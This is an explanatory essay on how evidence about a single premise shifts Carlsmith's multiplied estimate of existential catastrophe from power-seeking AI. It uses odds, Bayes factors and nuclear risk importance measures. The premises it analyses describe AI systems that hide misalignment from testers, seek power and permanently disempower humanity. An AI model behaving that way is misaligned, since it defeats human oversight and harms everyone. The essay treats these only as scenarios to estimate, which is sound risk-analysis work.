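# How much confirming an already-likely premise changes an AI risk estimate

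## An AI risk estimate as a product of premises

People who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence often list the premises that would all have to be true for it to happen in a particular way. They give each premise a probability, p, and multiply these to get the total probability, P. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith did this with six premises and arrived at a total of about 5%.

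Readers can easily misjudge how much new evidence about one premise changes a total of this kind. Carlsmith gave a probability of 0.8 to the premise that there will be strong incentives to build powerful, goal-directed AI systems. Suppose strong new evidence leads a reader who had accepted his figures to raise that probability to 0.95. The reader's doubt about the premise falls from one chance in five to one in twenty, which is a large change of mind, but the total rises only from 5.1% to 6.1%. The rise is this small because the total also depends on five other premises, whose probabilities have not changed.

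### Conditional probability and the product rule

The conditional probability of a claim is its probability on the assumption that some other claim is true. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, a survey of philosophical theories of evidence, give the standard definition, in which the upright bar means "given":

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

Multiplying both sides by P(B) turns the definition into a rule for finding the probability that two claims are both true:

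P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B).

A third claim, C, adds a factor for its probability assuming A and B are both true, so the probability of all three is P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | A and B). In a list of any length, each factor after the first is the probability of a claim given all the claims before it, and the product is the probability that every claim is true.

The rule works even when the claims depend on one another, because the conditional probabilities already account for any connection between them. But each probability must really be conditional on the earlier premises. If those premises describe a world full of tempting and badly controlled AI systems, then someone estimating how likely AI systems are to do enormous damage has to assume that world rather than today's. Carlsmith warns that people using his method may fail to imagine properly what they would think if the earlier premises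 had come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are.

His appendix contains a small example of the difference. He puts the probability that the relevant systems will be hard to align at 40%, given strong incentives to build them. In a shorter version of the argument, which omits the incentives premise, he puts it at 35%, because he thinks that without strong incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

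### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It pursues objectives by making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world, and this model is accurate enough to represent what the system would gain by acquiring and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

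The conclusion is that an existential catastrophe occurs by 2070. This roughly means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. The event could be extinction, but it does not have to be. The table paraphrases the premises and adds short labels.

| Premise | What it claims | Probability, given the premises above it | Probability that all premises so far are true |
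|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Building APS systems that will not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Damaging failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
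| 5. Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.14% to two decimal places. In 10,000 possible futures sorted according to Carlsmith's probabilities, APS systems become feasible in 6,500, and there are also strong incentives to build them in 5,200 of those. The alignment premise also holds in 2,080, and damaging failures follow in 1,352. Humanity loses power in about 541, and the loss is an existential catastrophe in about 514 of those.

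Carlsmith argues for some of these figures at much greater length than for others. The 65% for feasibility comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, and he invites readers with a different forecast to use their own. He supports the incentives premise mainly by arguing that systems that can plan and have a rich understanding of the world would be useful. In his March 2022 lecture, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he gives the examples of running companies, helping to design policy and acting as a personal assistant, which all seem to require these abilities. The 20% he leaves for doubt covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do such work instead. He is wary of the intuition that a given task obviously requires a given ability.

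The alignment premise concerns systems whose misaligned behaviour includes seeking power. Misaligned behaviour here means competently doing the wrong thing, which the lecture illustrates with an employee who cleverly steals the firm's money, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation through incompetence. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in this way under any circumstances. But his premise covers only the circumstances a system actually meets, and developers can restrict those circumstances and the system's abilities, as well as trying to shape its objectives. The premise also requires that the dangerous system look good enough to deploy. Ordinary testing should expose many problems before deployment unless the system successfully hides them, and he regards such deception as a fairly specific behaviour that may or may not turn out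 to be common. He therefore gives the premise a probability of 40%, one of the two lowest figures in the argument.

Given those three premises, he thinks damaging failures are more likely than not, because many organisations would have access to the systems, some of them would be careless, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. But a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and smaller accidents would probably give warning before losses reached that scale. Nearly everyone involved would also have reasons to prevent such losses.

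Carlsmith does not think this would necessarily lead to the disempowerment of the whole species, though a world where things had already gone so far would be in poor shape to recover. He admits that he has not thought very much about the last premise. His 5% doubt about it allows for the possibility that the systems in charge would create a good future anyway.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

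Carlsmith made these judgements in April 2021 and has since raised his total to above 10%. They are subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief that are not based on a record of past cases. He calls the total "highly-unstable" and says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are freshest in his mind. When he entered deliberately low and high figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In a discussion beneath *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post that announced the draft, he put the bottom of that range at 0.1%. Because the estimates vary so much, the second decimal place in 5.14% is useful only for checking the arithmetic.

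He also treats the product as a lower bound, because it covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. An AI system could still seize power if one of them were false, for instance if someone built it out of scientific curiosity even though there was no strong incentive to do so. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such power-seeking scenarios, an adjustment he describes as especially unprincipled. The estimate excludes other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to gain power for themselves.

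Carlsmith also worries about the number of premises. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so an author who splits an argument more finely may get a lower total for no good reason. Six premises at 80% each give a total of 26%, and twelve give 7%. If the twelve are just the original six each split in two, the drop comes only from the splitting. Carlsmith doesn't think people should stop splitting arguments, because an argument with one or two premises can hide how many things have to happen. A forecaster who commented on the draft also liked the method, saying that good forecasters commonly break a question into conditional steps and that this tends to correct a habit of overestimating the chance that something will happen. But the longest chain this forecaster could remember using had four steps, so six is at the high end of ordinary practice.

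As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a catastrophic loss of human power following from the other two. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. The agreement with his six-premise estimate is mildly reassuring at best, because he chose both sets of figures, was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and was trying to keep his probabilities consistent.

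He has two broader doubts. The scenario seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and such specific pictures of the future tend to be wrong. Also, most of the people he talks to about it already worry about it. He says he tried, "hazily", to allow for both doubts in the figures.

### Odds, log-odds and headroom

Probabilities are convenient for multiplying premises together, but less so for describing how much someone has changed their mind about one of them. The steps from 0.8 to 0.95 and from 0.4 to 0.55 are both 0.15, but the first is a larger change in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1 − p), so a premise at 0.8 has odds of 4, or four to one in favour. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of one half, positive above it and negative below.

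A premise's headroom is 1 − p, the amount its probability p can still rise before reaching 1. Carlsmith's six premises have only four different probabilities.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 19.00 | 2.94 | 0.05 |

Raising a probability from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the odds from 4 to 19, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.55 raises them only from 0.67 to 1.22. As a claim approaches certainty, its log-odds rise without limit, but the headroom left in its probability shrinks towards zero.

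Even conclusive evidence can't raise a probability by more than the headroom, as an example from Hájek and Joyce shows. A town has 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 990 are Baptists, 2 are Catholics and 8 are Buddhists. Someone picks a resident, Ellen, at random. Before learning anything about her, one should give a probability of 0.992 to the claim that she is not a Buddhist, which leaves headroom of only 0.008. Learning that she is a Baptist would make the claim certain and so raise its probability by 0.008. Learning that she is a Catholic would do the same.

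### Support for a premise and support for the conclusion

The puzzle about the incentives premise comes from confusing two meanings of "support". For Hájek and Joyce, evidence gives a claim incremental support if it makes the claim more probable than before. A claim has absolute support if its probability, given all the evidence, is above some threshold that matters. Either can occur without the other. For example, a positive AIDS test makes it more probable that the patient has the disease, but a false positive may still be the more likely explanation.

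At 0.95, the incentives premise has absolute support by almost any standard. The same evidence gives the conclusion incremental support, but at 6.1% the conclusion is still improbable. Hájek and Joyce note that a claim can be well supported even when the combination of that claim with a highly unlikely one is not. Carlsmith's conclusion rests on a combination of six claims, so showing that one of them is nearly certain doesn't show that the combination is likely.

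One might even deny that studies of the market for AI systems support the combination at all, since they bear only on incentives and the combination also includes claims about alignment and the fate of humanity. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a paradox for the view that evidence confirms any hypothesis that, together with background assumptions, logically implies that evidence. On that view, if evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms the hypothesis combined with any unrelated claim. The philosopher Theo Kuipers accepted this result because the evidence still gives no support to the unrelated claim itself.

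Something similar holds when support is probabilistic. Evidence that makes one premise more probable and is irrelevant to the rest also makes the whole combination more probable, so a commentator who says that it strengthens the case for AI catastrophe is right in the incremental sense. But the alignment and disempowerment premises remain as doubtful as they were. If the evidence does bear on them, it may lower the combined probability. For example, if companies were earning fortunes from AI agents that had proved easy to control, the incentives premise would become more probable, but this could easily be outweighed by a drop in the probability of the alignment premise.

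## How far confirming or refuting one premise can move the total

Carlsmith's total depends on six figures, but when only one of them changes, the other five make no difference to the factor by which the total rises or falls. Let p be the probability of the premise that changes and R the product of the other five, so that P = p × R. If new evidence moves the premise to a new probability, p′, and leaves R alone, the new total is P′ = p′ × R. Dividing the new total by the old one cancels R:

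P′ / P = p′ / p.

The total changes by the same factor as the premise. Raising the incentives premise from 0.8 to 0.95 multiplies the total by 0.95/0.8 = 1.1875, so the total in the opening example rose only from 5.14% to 6.10%. If the premise were certain to be true, the original 5.14% would be multiplied by 1.25, giving 6.42%, the highest total that evidence about incentives alone can produce.

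Evidence against the premise can change the total more than evidence for it. Suppose companies found that collections of narrow systems did nearly everything they wanted, and a reader therefore cut the premise's probability to 0.2. The total would fall to a quarter of its old value, or 1.28%. If the premise were false, the total would be zero, though that covers only catastrophes that need all six premises. Carlsmith says that if he learned that one or more of his premises were false, he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century.

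Refuting the incentives premise would lower the total by 5.14 percentage points, while proving it would add only 1.28, a quarter as much. In general, refuting a premise with probability p removes the whole total, P, and proving it adds P × (1 − p)/p. The ratio of loss to gain is therefore p/(1 − p), which is the premise's odds. For the 95% premise that humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe, the loss is 19 times the gain. For a premise below one half, the gain is larger than the loss. Carlsmith puts the premise that alignment is difficult at 40%, so proving it would add 7.71 points, while disproving it would remove the same 5.14.

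Because R cancels, the ratio rule also works for people who put little trust in the other five figures. Suppose two people accept 0.8 for incentives, but their other figures bring one to a total of 1% and the other to 10%. When the premise rises to 0.95, their totals rise to 1.19% and 11.9%. They still disagree by a factor of ten, but they agree that the news makes catastrophe about 19% more likely.

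The rule assumes that the evidence bears on only one premise. It also takes that premise's new probability as given, but how far a finding should move that probability depends on the strength of the evidence.

### Ceiling factors

A probability can't exceed 1, so the most a single premise can multiply the total by is 1/p, its ceiling factor.

| Premise | Probability | Ceiling factor | Total if the premise were certain |
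|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 1.54 | 7.90% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 1.25 | 6.42% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 2.50 | 12.84% |
| 4. Damaging failures | 65% | 1.54 | 7.90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 2.50 | 12.84% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 1.05 | 5.41% |

Conclusively proving any one of the six premises would leave the total below 13%, but conclusively refuting any one would reduce it to zero. This is true even of the last premise, which would barely raise the total if confirmed.

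The totals in the right-hand column don't depend on how likely the premise is now, since multiplying P by 1/p removes p from the product. A sceptic who gives the incentives premise 0.2 and agrees with Carlsmith about everything else would have a total of 1.28%. Proof of the premise would bring both their totals to 6.42%, but hers would rise fivefold and his by a quarter, because she had given the premise a lower probability.

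Ceiling factors also depend on how finely an author divides the argument. If Carlsmith had split the incentives premise into two claims of about 89% each, their product would still be 80%, but each claim would have a ceiling factor of only 1.12. Merging premises has the opposite effect. The 20% premise in his three-premise version has a ceiling factor of 5, twice the highest in the longer version, although the two totals are nearly the same. A claim with a low ceiling factor can still concern an important subject, because the factor measures only how much confirming the claim, as worded, could raise the total.

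### The total as a sum of logarithms

Percentage points are a poor way to divide the gap between 5.14% and 100% among the six premises. Making each premise certain while leaving the others at their original values gives six gains that add up to about 22 points, but the gap is nearly 95. The gains don't add up to the full gap because each one is larger when the other premises have higher probabilities.

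Logarithms solve this by turning the product into a sum. Taking the natural logarithm of the total and reversing the signs gives:

−ln P = (−ln p₁) + (−ln p₂) + … + (−ln p₆).

The left-hand side measures how far the total falls short of 1 on a logarithmic scale, and each term on the right is one premise's contribution to that shortfall. A premise with probability 1 contributes nothing, and the contribution grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

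| Premise | −ln p | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty (40%) | 0.916 | 31% |
| Disempowerment (40%) | 0.916 | 31% |
| Feasibility (65%) | 0.431 | 14.5% |
| Damaging failures (65%) | 0.431 | 14.5% |
| Incentives (80%) | 0.223 | 7.5% |
| Catastrophe (95%) | 0.051 | 1.7% |
| All six | 2.97 | 100% |

Halving a probability adds 0.693 to this measure, so a shortfall of 2.97 is a little over four halvings. The incentives premise accounts for about a third of one halving, and each 40% premise for about one and a third. Carlsmith's total is as low as 5% mainly because he doubts that alignment will be so difficult and that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power.

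The incentives premise contributes 0.223 of the shortfall, so evidence for it can remove at most that amount. Raising its probability to 0.95 removes 0.172, about three-quarters of the maximum, and going from 0.95 to certainty removes only the remaining 0.051. Lowering it to 0.2 would add 1.386, more than six times what certainty could remove.

These are logarithms of the probability itself, not log-odds. The rise from 0.8 to 0.95 looks large in log-odds, which measure how convinced someone is of the premise, but small in −ln p, which measures how much the premise still lowers the total.

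The logarithmic breakdown also gives a topic the same share when its premise is split. If an author divides the 80% premise about incentives into two equally likely parts, each contributes 0.112, and together they still contribute 0.223, even though each part has a lower ceiling factor than the original premise.

### Why elasticity cannot rank the premises

Analysts often compare the inputs of a model by their elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output for a one per cent change in an input. The percentages are relative, so a one per cent rise takes the incentives premise from 0.8 to 0.808. By the ratio rule, the total also rises by one per cent, from 5.14% to 5.19%. A one per cent rise in any other premise does exactly the same. In calculus notation, elasticity is the slope of the total, dP/dp, multiplied by p/P. The slope of a product with respect to one of its factors is the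 product of the others, P/p. The elasticity is therefore:

(P/p) × (p/P) = 1.

When probabilities are multiplied together, every premise has the same elasticity, whatever the numbers are. A ranking by elasticity would therefore make all six of Carlsmith's premises equally important, and a reader who didn't know why could mistake the tie for a finding about AI.

Elasticity also doesn't show how far each premise can rise before it reaches 1, because it describes only small changes. The 40% premises can rise by 150% of their present value, the incentives premise by 25%, and the last premise by about 5%. A 10% rise in the last premise is impossible because it would take the probability to 1.045.

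The tie between premises depends on how the author words the inputs, even if the underlying beliefs stay the same. Suppose Carlsmith had listed his doubts instead, with a 20% chance that incentives are weak and a 60% chance that alignment is manageable. Cutting the first doubt by one per cent of its value would raise the total by 0.25%, while cutting the second by the same proportion would raise it by 1.5%.

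The absolute slope, P/p, does differ between premises. It is the change in the total per unit change in a premise's probability, and it is largest for the least likely premises because the other probabilities then have the largest product. Adding five percentage points to a 40% premise raises the total by 0.64 points. The same addition raises it by 0.40 points for a 65% premise, 0.32 for the incentives premise and 0.27 for the last premise, which would then be certain.

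The slope does not account for headroom, which is how far a premise's probability can still rise. If the alignment premise rose to 0.99 and the others stayed the same, its slope would not change, but its probability could rise by only one more percentage point. Multiplying the slope by the headroom gives the largest possible gain in the total, which for the incentives premise is 0.0642 × 0.2, or 1.28 percentage points.

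### The same measures in nuclear risk analysis

Engineers who study the safety of nuclear plants have used these quantities for decades, under other names. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how likely various sequences of events are to end in an accident. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) trace its rise to the Apollo space programme and propose a version for AI systems. An important obstacle, in their view, is that nobody can easily divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid. Where there is little past data, they recommend placing likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than seeking exact probabilities.

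With bands that wide, most news about incentives would leave the estimate in the same band. Carlsmith's 5.14% lies between 1% and 10%, and would stay there if the probability of the incentives premise rose to 1 or fell to 0.2. Proving either 40% premise would move the total into the next band up, and refuting any premise would move it below every band.

A nuclear risk model often contains a fault tree, a diagram of how separate failures can combine to cause an accident. Engineers call the failures basic events and the accident, such as damage to the reactor core, the top event. Carlsmith's argument corresponds to a very simple fault tree in which six basic events must all happen to produce the top event. A true premise is equivalent to a failed component, since each makes the bad outcome more likely.

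The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "importance measures" for quantities that compare basic events. Its 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines several, four of which apply directly to the six premises.

Birnbaum importance, which Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the rate at which the top event's probability changes with the probability of one basic event. Haugen and Rausand show in *Importance of Basic Events* that it can be calculated without calculus. Let q be the probability of the basic event, Q₁ the probability of the top event if the basic event happens, and Q₀ its probability if the basic event doesn't. The top event's overall probability is q × Q₁ + (1 − q) × Q₀, which is a straight line in q with slope Q₁ − Q₀. In Carlsmith's argument, Q₀ is zero for every premise, so a premise's Birnbaum importance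 equals the total if that premise were certain, which is 0.064 for incentives and 0.128 for each 40% premise. Haugen and Rausand note that the measure ignores the basic event's own probability and suggest that this may be a weakness.

Risk achievement worth is the risk when a basic event's probability is set to 1, divided by the present risk. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) introduced it in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* to help engineers decide which equipment most needs maintenance and reliability checks. For Carlsmith's premises, it equals the ceiling factor, 1/p, where p is the premise's probability.

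Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018), in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, show that risk achievement worth can't exceed 1/p in any fault tree, where p is the probability of the basic event. If A is the basic event and B is the top event, risk achievement worth is P(B | A)/P(B), which equals P(A | B)/p by the definition of conditional probability. This is at most 1/p because P(A | B) can't exceed 1. Carlsmith's premises all reach this limit, because a catastrophe of the kind he describes can't happen unless every premise is true, so P(A | B) is 1 for each of them.

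Vrbanić and colleagues conclude that an unreliable component can't have a very large risk achievement worth. The risk estimate already includes its frequent failures, so assuming it always fails adds little. For a component that fails once in a thousand attempts, the same assumption could in principle multiply the risk by a thousand. Confirming a likely premise can raise the total only a little for the same reason. Carlsmith's 5.14% estimate, for example, already includes an 80% chance of strong incentives if the systems are feasible.

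Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk that would remain if the basic event's probability were zero. Vesely and colleagues intended it for choosing the improvements that would reduce risk the most. If any of Carlsmith's six premises is false, the remaining risk is zero, so the measure is infinite for all six. Analysts can also subtract the remaining risk from the present risk instead of dividing. Haugen and Rausand call this difference the improvement potential, and it is 5.14 percentage points for every premise.

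Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the present risk that would disappear if the basic event became impossible. It equals 1 for each of the six premises, because all of the risk would disappear if any one of them were impossible. Haugen and Rausand also describe criticality importance, which multiplies Birnbaum importance by the basic event's probability and divides the result by the top event's probability. This is the formula for elasticity, and it also equals 1 for each premise.

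| Premises | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty, disempowerment (40%) | 0.128 | 2.50 | infinite | 1 |
| Feasibility, damaging failures (65%) | 0.079 | 1.54 | infinite | 1 |
| Incentives (80%) | 0.064 | 1.25 | infinite | 1 |
| Catastrophe (95%) | 0.054 | 1.05 | infinite | 1 |

The premises tie on both measures of what happens when a premise is false, because the argument needs every premise and any false one reduces the total to zero. For anyone trying to prevent the catastrophe, completely falsifying any one premise would therefore do equal good according to the model, and the choice between them would depend on which is easiest to falsify. Only the columns that measure the effect of confirming a premise distinguish the premises. Birnbaum importance is one of these here because Q₀,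 the total when the premise is false, is always zero, so the measure depends only on the total when the premise is true.

Real plants rarely produce such ties, because accidents can usually happen in more than one way. Vrbanić and colleagues describe a system that fails if either of two components fails, each with a probability of 0.01. The system's failure probability is about 0.02. Making one component perfect halves the risk, so its risk reduction worth is 2. Assuming that one component has failed raises the probability from 0.02 to 1, a factor of 50, which is half the ceiling of 100. Measures that are useless for comparing Carlsmith's premises are informative in a system like this, and would be for his argument too if the model included other routes to catastrophe.

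The NRC's glossary also defines uncertainty importance, which is Birnbaum importance multiplied by the standard deviation of the basic event's probability. The standard deviation measures how far the analyst thinks the true probability might be from the estimate. If a reader's standard deviation were 0.1 for the alignment premise and 0.2 for the incentives premise, the two would have equal uncertainty importance, because the slope for alignment is twice as steep. A premise with a low ceiling factor can therefore still add a lot of uncertainty to the total if its probability is uncertain enough.

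### What US regulators say about combining measures

The NRC has had to decide how far to rely on these measures when sorting plant equipment by its importance to safety. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, explains that different measures give different insights and that the choice of definition is "somewhat arbitrary". It describes one scheme that rates equipment as high-risk if it meets any of three conditions: Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005 together with risk achievement worth above 2, Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.1, or risk achievement worth above 100. The committee noted that other schemes use other thresholds, and that nobody knew how such choices related to the actual frequency of core damage.

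Which of Carlsmith's premises rank as important can depend on the choice of measure and threshold. A Fussell-Vesely threshold of 0.1 would place all six in the high category. A threshold of 2 for risk achievement worth would select only alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and a threshold of 100 would exclude any premise with a probability above 1%. All of these results would be correct, because the two measures capture different things. Fussell-Vesely importance is high for all six because the argument needs every premise, while risk achievement worth measures how much the total would rise if a premise were confirmed.

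The committee didn't recommend a single best measure. It wanted the experts who classify the equipment to know the limits of whichever method they used, and to see sensitivity analyses and the results of alternative methods. Similarly, the NRC's 2011 guidance on changes to plant licences requires operators who use importance measures to check whether different data and assumptions would change their rankings.

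That guidance also warns that the rankings apply to individual contributors, not combinations, so a system can matter a lot even if none of its parts ranks highly. The same can happen with premises. Carlsmith's four most likely premises have ceiling factors between 1.05 and 1.54, but if all four became certain, the total would triple to 16%. In its 2018 revision, the NRC tells decision-makers to consider the numerical results alongside traditional engineering analysis, because no single analysis is sufficient.

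Both the committee and the NRC would rather have analysts recalculate the risk than infer a change in risk from a ranking. They accept importance measures largely because recalculation is sometimes impractical, for example when nobody can say how much a maintenance rule affects a valve's failure rate. A product of six premises is easy to recalculate once someone has chosen the new probabilities. An author who ranks the incentives premise can therefore also report that the total is zero if the premise is false, 5.14% at the premise's current probability, and 6.42% if it is true.

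## Measuring the strength of the evidence in log-odds

Raising the probability of the incentives premise from 0.8 to 0.95 takes much stronger evidence than lowering it to 0.65, although both are changes of 15 percentage points. The rise multiplies the premise's odds by 4.75, from 4 to 19, while the fall divides them by only 2.15. If the evidence against the premise were as strong as the evidence needed for the rise, it would divide the odds by 4.75, to 0.84, and lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.457.

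Although these findings are equally strong, the favourable one raises Carlsmith's total by 18.75%, while the unfavourable one lowers it by 43%, to 2.94%.

### Bayes factors and weight of evidence

The number by which a finding multiplies the odds of a claim is the finding's Bayes factor. To calculate it, one divides the probability of the finding if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false:

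new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

A Bayes factor above 1 supports the claim, and one below 1 counts against it. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) traces the method to a 1935 paper and a later book by Harold Jeffreys.

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the logarithm of the Bayes factor the "weight of evidence". Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so adding the weight of evidence to a claim's old log-odds gives its new log-odds. Good worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, where Turing used Bayes factors in 1941. Good finds the formula in a 1921 article by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, and *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, also concludes that articles promoting Bayes factors predate Turing's work.

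Paul Horwich suggested a simpler measure of support, the change in a claim's probability. Good rejects this measure by comparing three rises of 0.25. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 requires a Bayes factor of 3, a rise from 0.75 to 1 requires conclusive proof, and a rise from 0.9 to 1.15 is impossible.

Horwich also suggested dividing the new probability by the old one, as J. L. Mackie had before him, and Good thinks this has a similar flaw. That ratio, p′/p, is the correct factor for updating the total, but it doesn't measure how strong the evidence was. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, point out that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and one from 0.2 to 0.4 both double the probability, but the first adds 0.811 to the log-odds and the second 0.981.

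A Bayes factor of 4.75 has a weight of 1.56 in natural logarithms. Turing also measured weights in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm, which gives 6.8 decibans here. According to Good, the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive is roughly one deciban, a Bayes factor of about 5/4.

Raftery (1996) calls a Bayes factor between 3 and 20 "positive" evidence and one between 20 and 150 "strong", and treats anything higher as stronger still. A factor of 4.75 is therefore near the bottom of the "positive" range. The table applies three Bayes factors to the incentives premise, starting from a probability of 0.8 each time.

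| Bayes factor | Premise if the evidence is for it | Total | Premise if the evidence is against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.923 | 5.93% | 0.571 | 3.67% |
| 20 | 0.988 | 6.34% | 0.167 | 1.07% |
| 150 | 0.998 | 6.41% | 0.026 | 0.17% |

Evidence for the premise with a Bayes factor of 150 raises the total by only half a percentage point more than evidence with a factor of 3. When the evidence is against the premise, the same difference in strength lowers the total by a further 3.5 percentage points.

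Someone estimating a Bayes factor has to consider how likely the evidence would be if the premise were false. For example, Carlsmith expects systems that lack planning or strategic awareness to play a key role in the economy whether or not the incentives premise is true. Large sales of AI services would then be nearly as likely if the premise were false, so their Bayes factor would be close to 1. A finding that customers get much better results from systems that plan than from collections of narrow tools would have a higher Bayes factor.

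Evidence that the cheapest way to make a useful AI system also makes it a planner would support the premise too, even if customers don't want planning for its own sake. Carlsmith explains the incentive by analogy. If people buy tables, and the most efficient tables to build are flammable, manufacturers have an incentive to build flammable tables.

The 0.8 is conditional on APS systems being feasible, so both probabilities in the Bayes factor must be too. Good's notation has a separate term for such background information.

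### How much the total changes per unit of evidence

Let L be the premise's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The slope of L with respect to p is

dL/dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)),

so each small unit of log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p). Since P = p × R, ln P = ln p + ln R. If R, the product of the other premises, stays fixed, a change in ln P equals the change in ln p, which is the change in p divided by p:

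d(ln P)/dL = p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p.

A small weight of evidence changes the total by a percentage proportional to one minus the premise's probability. A weight of 0.01 changes the total by about 0.2% when the premise's probability is 0.8, and by about 0.05% when it is 0.95.

For larger amounts of evidence, the headroom changes along the way. A Bayes factor B takes the premise's odds to Bp/(1 − p). Converting these back to a probability and dividing by p gives the exact factor for the total:

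P′/P = B / (1 − p + pB).

As B grows without limit, this approaches 1/p, the ceiling factor. The next table shows the slope and the effect of a Bayes factor of 4.75 in each direction.

| Premise's probability, p | Change in ln P per unit of log-odds, 1 − p | Total if the evidence is for the premise | Total if the evidence is against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | +245% | −77% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | +171% | −75% |
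| 0.40 | 0.60 | +90% | −69% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | +65% | −65% |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | +38% | −57% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | +19% | −43% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | +8.6% | −27% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | +4.1% | −16% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | +0.8% | −3.6% |

When a premise is more than 50% likely, evidence against it changes the total estimate more than equally strong evidence for it. Both effects shrink as the premise becomes more likely. Someone who is 99% sure of a premise should lower the total estimate by less than 4% after a moderately strong finding against it.

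The total can still fall sharply, but the more likely the premise was, the more evidence this takes. Under the exact formula, a tenfold fall requires a Bayes factor against the premise of (10 − p)/(1 − p), where p is the premise's prior probability. That is 16 for a premise at 0.4, 46 at 0.8 and 181 at 0.95. So a weak counterexample to a very likely premise does not show that the whole estimate is worthless.

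Each successive confirmation has less effect. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.15 for the incentives premise, keeps Carlsmith's other figures, then learns of several independent findings, each with a Bayes factor of 4.75.

| Findings so far | Premise | Total | Rise in the total from the latest finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.151 | 0.97% | |
| 1 | 0.457 | 2.94% | 204% |
| 2 | 0.800 | 5.14% | 75% |
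| 3 | 0.950 | 6.10% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.989 | 6.35% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 0.998 | 6.41% | 0.9% |

The fifth finding is as strong as the first, but it barely changes the overall risk estimate because the reader is already almost sure of the premise.

### The log-odds of the conclusion

The conclusion has log-odds too, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the total. A small weight of evidence on the premise changes P by P(1 − p) per unit. Dividing this by P(1 − P), the change in P per unit of the conclusion's own log-odds, gives:

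change in the conclusion's log-odds per unit of the premise's log-odds = (1 − p)/(1 − P).

For the incentives premise, this ratio is 0.2/0.949, or about 0.21. If the other five premises were certain, P would equal p and the ratio would be 1, so any evidence for the premise would be equally strong evidence for the conclusion.

The ratio of 0.21 holds only for small changes. When the incentives premise rises from 0.8 to 0.95, its log-odds rise by 1.56, but the conclusion's rise by only 0.18. Evidence that multiplies the premise's odds by 4.75 therefore multiplies the odds of catastrophe by only 1.20. That increase is about 0.8 decibans, slightly less than the smallest weight of evidence that Good thinks people can perceive. Evidence of the same strength against the premise divides the odds of catastrophe by 1.79, a change of 2.5 decibans.

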